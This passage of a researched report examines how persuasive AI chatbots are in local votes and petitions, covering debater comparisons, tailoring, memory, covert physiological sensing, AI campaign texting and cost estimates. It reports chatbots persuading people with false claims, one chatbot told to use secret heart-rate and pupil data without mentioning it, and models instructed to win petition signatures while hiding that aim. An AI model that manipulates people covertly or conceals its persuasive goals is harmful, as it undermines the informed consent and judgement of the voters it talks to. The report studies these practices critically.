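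The scores are only a rough measure of accuracy, because the fact-checker sometimes marked down statements for being one-sided. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to another praising Trump's integrity, in both cases partly because the passage was biased. Other low scores reflected factual errors, such as a claim that Harris supported Medicare for All, a government health insurance plan she had dropped. A politically mixed panel of about 800 people agreed on average with the fact-checker on all 80 statements they reviewed, so simple political bias is unlikely to explain the gap between the candidates.

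On the psychedelics measure, the chatbots for the two sides were about equally accurate, with a typical score of 90. So a town can't assume that one side of a ballot question will get a less truthful chatbot, and would have to check.

### Against champion debaters

Campaigns could always hire people to argue for them, so it matters whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy statements, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best performer won £1,000. Participants then had a text conversation with either a debater or an AI model, without being told which.

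Ordinary survey workers moved people by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than AI, even though some had practised for hours.

AI also won over more opponents than humans did. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some people would probably have crossed the midpoint of the scale anyway, so the difference between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%. A difference of that size could help a campaign in a close local vote.

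Afterwards the researchers tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers slowed it down and made it write less. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half to write them, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied almost exactly with the coached debaters. Conversations with the slower AI lasted just as long, so the lead did not come from longer conversations.

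This suggests that AI was more persuasive because it made more claims, and that it was not much better at arguing. The number of claims also predicted persuasion among the human groups, and after controlling for it, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people. But the limits also changed the length of the messages and the wait for them, so the test cannot fully isolate the effect of the number of claims. The rules also handicapped the debaters by barring them from pasting in prepared text, so a campaign volunteer with ready-made answers might do better.

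### How much remains afterwards

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues recontacted their American participants after more than a month and estimated that about a third of the shift in candidate preference had lasted. They reached this estimate by comparing each person's later change with their immediate change. When they compared the two groups directly, the remaining difference in preference was too small to distinguish from zero.

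The longest follow-up comes from the debating experiments. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could easily be due to chance.

The small effect that lasted is evidence that participants did not change their answers only to please the researchers, since people are unlikely to keep that up for months. Because most of the effect fades, timing matters a great deal. A campaign that reaches residents in the week before a vote gets nearly the whole effect, and the council may then sign a lease that outlasts most of the change in opinion by decades.

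All of these figures come from people who were paid to take part. Outside an experiment, many residents would close the chat after one message, and those who stayed would also hear from the other side. The effect on a whole town would therefore be smaller than on a person who has the conversation.

### Many reasons, and little checking

In the chatbot experiments, opinions moved most when the chatbot gave people many apparent facts, and less when it told stories, appealed to their values or told them what others thought. Vargiu and Nai report that, of the 27 chatbot techniques Lin and colleagues examined, giving facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less persuasive. These findings point away from Bernays's argument in the 1920s that people seldom know why they want things, and that a persuader should therefore look behind their stated reasons.

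That doesn't refute Bernays. His methods, such as holding an exhibition of music rooms or getting a senator to wear a cotton suit, aren't available to a chatbot, and they were meant to work over months on people who weren't paying attention. He also cared about what people did, and facts may matter less for changing behaviour than for changing opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that one of the best approaches for changing opinions was the worst at getting people to sign a petition.

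Facts matter in this kind of persuasion, but whether that makes it rational depends partly on why making more claims works better, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, and a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Persuasion would be rational in both cases. But people may instead take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which would mean they are hardly assessing the claims at all.

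The results on false claims are more worrying. In the debating experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people felt they had learned as much from the false ones. The share of false claims also barely affected whether participants thought their partner had lied. A resident who changes her mind after 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has been given plenty of reasons, but has had no time to check them and probably can't tell which are false.

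## What tailoring the message to the person adds

Bernays could tailor his appeals only to groups, but a chatbot can write one for each person. In the largest experiments, personal information added less than half a point to a chatbot's persuasive effect, much less than many people expect. Results from studies designed specifically to test tailoring range from large gains to losses.

### What the chatbot has to know

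Suppose the developer in the invented town sends every resident the same argument:

> The data centre would pay the town $3 million a year in property tax. That would repair the roads and keep the library open without raising anyone's taxes.

One resident is a retired bus driver of 71 who owns her house. A chatbot that knows this might write to her:

> A pension doesn't go up every year the way prices do. The data centre would pay the town $3 million a year in property tax, so the council could repair the roads without asking for more money from people who have already paid off their homes.

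The money is the same in both versions. The tailored one leaves out the library and presents the benefit she seems most likely to care about, without disclosing that it draws on her age and the fact that she has no mortgage.

The chatbot needs only a demographic and political profile to write it, with facts such as age, occupation and party, and a campaign can find much of that in voter databases. Tailoring the message to her personality or moral values takes more work, because the campaign has to give her a questionnaire or infer her traits from traces such as Facebook likes, social media posts and card spending. If she values loyalty, the chatbot might write about looking after the town.

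A chatbot that remembers past conversations can use anything she has told it, such as that she struggled with her heating bill in March. Finally, if she wears a watch or headset that measures signals from her body, a chatbot could use those signals live. A profile stays the same throughout a conversation, but her pulse may change while she reads a sentence about water, and the chatbot could change its tone in the next sentence.

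### The early results

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported gains from tailoring across seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. In one, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements that OpenAI's GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities. Extraverts tended to prefer the advertisement for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted people's preferences, but agreeableness didn't. The same three traits predicted preferences when the researchers repeated the test with 471 people. Telling participants that an AI had aimed the advertisements at particular personalities made no detectable difference.

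These participants chose between an advertisement for extraverts and one for introverts. An extravert might easily prefer the first but like an ordinary advertisement just as much, so a campaign can't tell from this result whether tailoring is worth the effort.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) has a similar problem. Participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents had a profile of the participant. Facing GPT-4 with a profile, rather than a human opponent, raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side by 81.2%, but that figure combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the profile. Comparing GPT-4 with and without a profile isolates the effect of tailoring, and this comparison originally appeared to show a clear gain. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that they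 had miscalculated. Their corrected estimate is that the profile raised the odds by 48.7%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 3% fall to more than a doubling.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored messages with good untailored ones in a much larger experiment. They collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans. For each tailored message, they gave GPT-4 between one and nine facts and told it to hide the tailoring. Each participant outside the control group read one message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some messages used facts that were wrong for the reader, to test whether any gain came from matching the message to the person accurately.

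| Issue | Untailored message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to a wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The numbers are percentage-point changes compared with people who read no message. Tailored messages did worse on average than the untailored one, though that difference could be due to chance. They did clearly worse on China and NATO. Tailoring a message to nine facts about the reader worked no better than tailoring it to one.

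Teeny and Matz, who had worked on the iPhone experiments, cautioned that this did not prove AI tailoring useless. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, and said they expected tailoring to show an advantage with later models or other methods.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from giving GPT-4 each reader's age, religion, job, home town and politics. They tested messages about immigration on 1,862 people and messages about politics in the classroom on another 1,819. Their studies could have detected an advantage of about two points. They had a model summarise the main argument of every message in one sentence. The tailored messages differed from the generic ones in presentation, but their main arguments were largely the same, which may be why tailoring helped so little.

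### Facts that bear on the choice

Two experiments from 2026 used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, and got nearly opposite results.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three unnamed drug companies. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked the shares again. For half of them, the chatbot tied its argument in every reply to something about their life, such as their job, income, age or household. The evidence and the order of the arguments were the same for both groups.

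Among people who got these personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who didn't get them. The first group's new rankings also ended up closer to the chatbot's, but how likely they said they were to invest did not shift any further. In a separate test, matching the chatbot's conversational style to the participant's personality had no clear effect on rankings after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

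Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, used a question closer to local politics. They told 407 British participants about an invented city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The tailored version said it would use the participant's background in its explanations, and drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

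When the chatbot spoke in a neutral tone, tailoring made it less persuasive. The tailored version lowered people's confidence in the experts by about seven points less, on a 100-point scale, than the untailored version did. Adding compliments and emojis made the tailored chatbot about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither the tailoring nor the compliments and emojis detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget went on to reject it.

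The most likely explanation for the difference is that the personal facts were relevant to the decision in one experiment but not in the other. An investor's age and income are reasons to care more or less about risk. But a keen gardener learns nothing about the budget when a flood barrier is explained in terms of gardening, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that such padding may have diluted the chatbot's arguments. This explanation is only a guess, since the two experiments also differed in their topics, participants and instructions. If it is right, a message to the retired bus driver about taxes on a fixed income is more likely to work than one comparing the data centre to a bus depot. It would also be easier to defend as rational persuasion, because it gives her a reason that applies to her.

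### Ratings, stereotypes and wrong guesses

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) points out that people can like a message more without changing their minds. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, also warn that ratings may overstate persuasion, partly because people give the answers they think they should. Their meta-analysis pooled seven studies of AI and human persuaders, but only one of its 12 comparisons involved a personalised chatbot, so it can't settle whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive.

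Ratings of a chatbot's quality can also fail to show how much it influenced people. In the investment experiment, the chatbot that used people's personal details changed more rankings than the other one, but people judged it no more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. They did notice that it had influenced them more. A campaign or regulator that only asked people how good the chatbot was would have concluded that tailoring had no effect.

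Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured how much people actually gave. Participants read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. People wrote some of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the others. Some posts were for a general audience, and others were tailored to one of 24 types of reader, defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity.

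In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts raised 13.7% of the available bonus and generic posts raised 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The AI's posts were the same both times, so the gain must have come from the new human writers, the new participants or chance. The new writers were ordinary Americans rather than students and graduates in behavioural science, and they wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. Ratings again did not match behaviour, as readers in the second experiment gave the AI's tailored and generic posts almost identical scores for persuasiveness, 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

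People in both experiments rated the AI's posts less persuasive than generic ones when the posts targeted the wrong type of reader. In the political experiment, messages tailored to the wrong profile had half the effect of untailored ones. Real campaigns will mistarget people more often than researchers do, because the researchers used facts participants had just supplied about themselves, whereas a voter database can be years out of date.

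Even with an accurate profile, much of the tailoring is guesswork. Hackenburg and Margetts note that a model may be wrong about what a group believes, and that the training meant to make models helpful can push them towards the most common view within a group. The model then writes for a typical Democrat or pensioner. The retired bus driver may spend every Thursday at the library and care about it far more than about her taxes. If so, the tailored message left out the one argument that would have persuaded her, which the generic message included.

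### A chatbot that reads the pulse

Bernays wrote of controlling the masses without their knowing it. The closest test of anything like that with a chatbot is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which a chatbot received information from people's bodies without their knowledge.

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 40, recruited through a university, each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. They wore virtual-reality headsets with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. They had picked topics on which they held clear views, such as AI ethics or the cost of living, and the chatbot argued the opposite.

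In two of the conversations, the chatbot received a summary of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. It was instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two conversations, it received neither the data nor those instructions. The headset looked and felt the same throughout, and participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

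While the sensing was secret, people gave the chatbot an average of 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had their signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Their opinions moved too. Across all four conversations, sensing went with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale. People moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, and in 12 of 46 without it. (The researchers left out three conversations that began from a neutral opinion.)

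This effect is surprisingly large. On a 100-point scale it would be nearly ten points, about as much as a whole persuasive conversation achieved in the experiments with tens of thousands of people. But the study had only 24 participants, so the estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to 18. Small studies that find a clear effect also tend to overestimate its size.

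It is also unclear whether the gain came from reading the listener's body. The chatbot with the signals was more assertive. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the other chatbot's, and its conversations were slightly shorter. Perhaps a chatbot is more persuasive when it makes statements than when it keeps asking questions. In a preliminary test, the instruction to adapt seldom produced a visible change without the signals, so the data did affect what the chatbot wrote. But nobody tested whether another person's heart rate, or random numbers, would have worked equally well. If they had, the gain would not have come from sensing how the listener felt. Wei and colleagues don't claim that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately, and a change in heart rate is an ambiguous sign of emotion.

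After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and its advantage from the signals shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, too little to distinguish from zero. But its effect on their opinions did not clearly fall. One participant said that even after being told, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." If this pattern held up, it would be troubling, because telling people about the sensing would make them think less of the chatbot without protecting them from it.

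However, the conversations after disclosure always came last. People may have been tired, used to the chatbot, or discussing topics that interested them less, so we can't attribute the drop in ratings to the disclosure. Order is less of a problem for the main result on secret sensing, because the researchers varied whether the first or the second conversation used the signals.

A campaign could do this only if the resident wore a suitable device and the chatbot had access to its data. Typing on an ordinary phone would not be enough. Whether secretly using such data would invalidate her consent is a separate question, and it would matter even if the signals added very little.

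### Five days of memory, and years of it

The assistant a resident uses for recipes, letters and medical worries has much more time to gather information about her than a campaign's chatbot, which may talk to her only once.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of a chatbot's memory over five consecutive days. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and a third had no personal information.

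The study measured how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they told it, whether they regretted doing so and how willing they were to take its advice. The study did not measure political opinions, and the chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone to support a cause.

People felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, but by about the same amount whether or not it knew anything about them. After the first session, people were less willing to follow advice from either personalised version than from the one that wasn't personalised. The version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, so the instruction to personalise may itself have put people off. The gap was much smaller by the last session.

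Counts from the transcripts suggest that people's disclosures increased faster when the chatbot had a memory, although people did not report telling it more. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the overall average was not quite clear enough to rule out chance. If the effect is real, an assistant with a memory would gradually collect the information needed for tailoring from people who hadn't noticed they were revealing more.

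Nobody has tested the effects of tailoring over several years, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already store information about their users. Rahman and colleagues describe how, in June 2026, ChatGPT began letting people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". An assistant like that might have a record of the retired bus driver's vote against the last tax increase, her love of the library, and the arguments that have changed her mind before. It would be much less likely to treat her as a typical pensioner. She might also trust it because it had given her good advice about her boiler and her blood pressure tablets, whereas a campaign chatbot would have no such history with her.

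The assistant would not necessarily be much more persuasive. Nine facts worked no better than one in the political experiment, and a good untailored argument may already contain most of what would persuade her. But that experiment used the facts to tailor a single written message, and we can't extrapolate from it to thousands of conversations. Argyle and colleagues left open whether repeated contact would change their results, and five days is very little time for a relationship to develop. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting consenting long-standing users, switching off the assistant's memory for a random half, and comparing how far a conversation about a ballot measure changed each group's views. Researchers outside the companies would find it hard to do this without their help.

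## From changed opinions to signatures and votes

Most of the experiments so far measured opinions, but the developer needs signatures on a petition or a majority on a ballot. A resident who has been persuaded to support the data centre may still not vote.

### Real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, in which 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions. The causes included protecting trees, changing the voting system and ending the two-child limit on welfare payments. Each participant rated a petition and the organisation behind it, then exchanged messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model was instructed to get participants to sign without revealing this aim, except in the control group, where it discussed something neutral, such as recycling.

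To sign, people had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Each point here means one more signer per 100 people, rather than a point on an agreement scale, so for every 100 people who talked to the persuasive AI in the second experiment, about 20 more signed than would have otherwise. The researchers also reviewed earlier petition experiments and found smaller effects in many of them, including some that used face-to-face canvassing.

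The AI had less success when the action took money or effort. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, and the conversation added 8p to the average donation. They could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. People who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and that difference was no longer clear when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. Voting takes more effort than typing an email address, so the 19.7 points are probably a poor guide to how many people a chatbot could persuade to vote.

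### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second, and the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was close to zero both times (0.05 and 0.18). With so few points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the results on learning also suggest that the two effects are not closely linked. Where participants said they had learned more, opinions shifted much further but signing did not increase.

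The eight strategies came from research on what gets people to act. One gave the participant facts about the issue, and another gave evidence that individual actions make a difference. A third stirred up empathy and outrage, a fourth told her she was someone who acts on her values, and a fifth asked her to imagine regretting it if she did nothing. The sixth led her from values she shared to an explicit promise, and the seventh helped her plan exactly when, where and how she would act. The last described the other seven to the model and let it choose.

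Letting the model choose the strategy worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and the gradual promise (20.6). Facts about the issue had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points, but this was still about two-thirds of the best result. A campaign that wants signatures may therefore gain more from starting additional conversations than from perfecting its script. The strategies differed far more in their effect on support for the petition, and some had no clear effect on it.

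The most likely explanation is that the AI had two different effects. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. The second effect is mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act. The researchers counted people as supporters only if they scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, so the other group included undecided and lukewarm people as well as opponents. This analysis was exploratory, but a check suggested that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters had little room to move up the scale.

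Petition signatures can increase without any increase in approval. Suppose 2,000 residents of the invented town already like the idea of the data centre but haven't signed the developer's petition. If a chatbot talks to all of them and raises signing by 20 percentage points, the petition gains 400 names. A council that treats signatures as a measure of approval would wrongly conclude that the data centre had gained 400 supporters.

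Each of those signatures may be sincere, and unions and parties have always tried to turn out their own supporters. But a longer list isn't evidence that residents changed their minds. Bernays listed converting opponents and getting supporters to act as separate objectives, and a petition can't show which of them a campaign has achieved.

### Texting in the 2026 midterms

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local support. He called himself "personally pretty against AI", yet his campaign used AI chatbots to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of campaigns tried this before November's midterm elections.

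In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a Republican strategist says that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and that the AI takes over if the voter replies. The campaign supplies the material the chatbot may use and tells it how to deal with voters. The chatbot answers questions and records what each voter cares about, and in some campaigns it also tries to change voters' minds. Bernays had to pay for questionnaires and interviews before he could choose his themes, whereas these campaigns learn what voters worry about from the same conversations in which they make their case.

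It is hard to know how many campaigns did this, because the companies selling the service say their clients prefer not to talk about it. One such company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached about half its target of more than 100 for the year. Experts told Javaid that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. In April, a Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expected AI agents to phone voters to persuade them, but described such agents as still to come.

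California and North Dakota require a campaign to disclose in its first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, so what voters were told depended partly on where they lived. The best-documented case comes from Wisconsin, where a group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to help elect Chris Taylor to the state's Supreme Court in April. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) quotes a text in which the chatbot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Voters could learn from this introduction that they were dealing with software, but not that the group had picked them because it thought they were undecided.

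A campaign may lose very little by admitting that its chatbot is an AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. The chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a vendor said that some people are keener to reply when they know they are texting with an AI, but he had only anecdotes to support this and a commercial interest in the claim.

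Much less is known about results. The Wisconsin group texted more than 1.1 million people, and just over 10,000 replied, fewer than one in 100. Deseret News (2026) reports that those conversations took place in less than three weeks. Taylor won easily, but she might have done so without the chatbot.

Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about one for every 100 texts. It also said 5 to 10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if the company texts most people several times, or if it doesn't count a curt reply as a conversation. Between 10 and 20% of those who respond exchange 10 or more texts, and a few talk to the chatbot for hours.

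These figures come from the campaigns and their suppliers, and they count messages rather than votes. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the texts worked. A campaign could run one by leaving a random part of its list untexted, checking public records of who voted, and asking people in both groups how they voted.

### The price of a persuaded voter

To find out whether chatbots are a cheap way to win people over, Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs to get voters into a conversation as well as what happens once they are in one. Their estimate is $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. The version published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science puts the top of the range at $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

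The researchers calculated the price per person persuaded by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the share of people whose support would last. In their first experiment, a conversation raised the share of people who backed the lower fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher making the case did equally well. They then tried to recruit people for conversations in the real world, partly through advertisements on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company.

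| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The video's effect is so small in this table because people in the experiment had to watch it, while people at home may not pay attention. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment, and used the lowest answer, 1%. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect.

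The result of the comparison depends on this choice. The median expert thought 14% of the video's effect would survive, which would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than for any of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot. The chatbot may also lose some of its effect, since the people who came through Meta were less willing to engage with it than the survey participants were. The figures therefore don't show that chatbots are cheaper.

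Their conclusion that older methods are easier to scale up is better supported. A campaign can buy millions of views on YouTube, but a chatbot can only talk to voters who are willing to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. The survey site had about 110,000 active users in the whole United States, so a campaign that reached all of them and persuaded 5% would win over 5,500 people.

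Newer models may persuade voters at a lower cost. The chatbots in these experiments ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they did no better than human persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven later models on two issues and found that they shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. If a model is twice as persuasive, each persuaded voter costs half as much, but a campaign still has to get people to talk to it.

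### Counting votes in the invented town

Suppose all 20,000 voters in the invented town will vote, and 48% of them favour the data centre. That makes 9,600 for Yes and 10,400 for No, so Yes wins if 401 people switch from No to Yes.

If a conversation raises the average resident's chance of voting Yes by 10 percentage points, every 10 conversations produce one extra Yes vote on average. The developer then needs about 4,000 conversations if they take place the day before the vote. But the follow-up surveys showed that opinions drift back over time. If only 40% of the effect lasts a month, a conversation held a month before the vote raises the chance of a Yes by only four points, and the developer needs about 10,000 conversations, enough to reach half the town.

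The 10 points are an assumption, because most of the experiments measured how strongly paid participants agreed with a statement, not how they voted. The college-fees experiment comes closer to measuring votes, since its 13 points refer to people who became supporters, but these participants were also paid and no ballot followed. The calculation also leaves out the opposing side, which can run its own chatbot.

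Even on these generous assumptions, the developer would struggle to reach enough people, because one voter in five would have to take part. The 4,000 conversations would cost about $15,000 at $3.68 each, which is little compared with the cost of a data centre. The table shows what would happen if the developer contacted all 20,000 voters and they responded as people have elsewhere.

| If residents responded like... | Residents who talk | Extra Yes votes |
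|---|---|---|
| Voters texted in Wisconsin | about 180 | 18 |
| People who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1 | about 180 | 18 |
| Vector Political's highest figure for replies | 2,000 | 200 |
| What Yes needs | about 4,000 | about 400 |

The third row overstates the gain, because it counts every reply as a full conversation. If only 10 to 20% of those 2,000 people exchanged 10 or more texts, the developer would have 200 to 400 full conversations and gain 20 to 40 votes. Sending more texts may not help much. Phones increasingly filter out political texts, and one woman in Cleveland told Javaid that she gets up to five a day and that they make her feel "super, super annoyed".

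General assistants such as ChatGPT don't have this problem, because the voter starts the conversation. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), but political questions still seem to be a small part of that use. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned firm, of 650,000 political questions a week. That is about one for every 400 adults, or 50 a week in a town of 20,000, across all political subjects. The number would presumably rise before a local vote, but the developer doesn't control what those assistants tell people.

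The developer could also mobilise supporters instead of converting opponents. Suppose only half the town votes, and voters and non-voters both split 48 to 52. Yes then loses by 4,800 to 5,200, while another 4,800 supporters stay at home. If 401 of them vote, Yes wins without anyone changing their mind. A chatbot that raised turnout by 20 points, as it raised signing, would need to talk to about 2,000 of these supporters.

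A gain that large is unlikely, because people can sign a petition while the conversation is fresh but usually vote later and somewhere else. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw tested whether one ordinary text could get inactive voters to update their registration. In Rhode Island, about 10% of those who got the text did so, compared with 9% of those who didn't. In Ohio, the figures were 5% and 4%. A single text is much weaker than a conversation, but if the chatbot raised turnout by only one percentage point, reaching all 4,800 supporters at home would bring out 48 of them.

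Tailoring makes little difference to any of this. In the largest experiments, personal information added 0.43 points to a chatbot's effect. If that raised the chance of a Yes vote by the same amount, 10,000 conversations held just before polling day would add about 43 Yes votes. If the conversations took place a month earlier and the gain faded like the rest of the chatbot's effect, they would add about 17. Since each switch moves one vote from No to Yes, 43 switches can overturn a margin of at most 85 votes in 20,000. The vote on tax districts in Port Washington, Wisconsin, was decided by 1,339 votes, with about 4,000 people voting.

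## Where the comparison with mid-century advertising holds and fails

In the 1950s, many Americans feared that advertisers had found a way of changing minds that ordinary good sense couldn't resist. People now fear persuasive chatbots for much the same reason. The journalist Vance Packard brought the fear of advertisers to a mass audience with *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), which described advertisers hiring psychologists to discover customers' unconscious wants, and politicians and fundraisers starting to copy them. The book topped the New York Times non-fiction list that August and had three million copies in print by 1975.

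### What the advertisers claimed

The best-known of these psychologists was Ernest Dichter, who came to New York from Vienna in 1938. Reading Design's *The Hidden Persuader* reports that he wrote to six large corporations offering "some interesting new ideas". In his method, motivational research, he interviewed people at length about ordinary things such as baths and cars, and interpreted their answers much as a psychoanalyst would. He told Chrysler that men saw a convertible as a mistress and the sedan they bought as a wife. During the 1952 presidential campaign, he announced that the arguments over inflation and Korea would have very little effect on the result, which would depend on the candidates' emotional appeal.

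In one of Packard's examples, a firm that tested packaging gave housewives the same detergent in three different boxes to try for a few weeks. The women complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, but they loved the one in the blue and yellow box.

Most of this evidence, like Bernays's stories about his clients, came from people selling the service, and Packard devoted a chapter to doubts about it. The chairman of an advertising industry committee said in 1954 that the largest sample he had come across was 200 people. Two years later, he knew of only one attempt to check whether any of the methods worked. An executive at a motivational research firm admitted that some researchers had written their reports before they had all the test results.

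The most famous claim from mid-century advertising was false. In September 1957, market researcher James Vicary told reporters he had flashed the words "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a New Jersey cinema screen for 1/3,000 of a second at a time. He said popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. He could never reproduce the result, and the cinema's manager said no such test had taken place. In 1962 Vicary admitted it had been a gimmick. By then the CIA had produced a report on the technique's potential.

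### What campaigns achieve when somebody measures them

Researchers have since run experiments that randomly assign who hears from a campaign. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 of these field experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate is that contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. When campaigns persuaded people early, the effect had worn off by election day, and attempts to persuade people close to the election failed.

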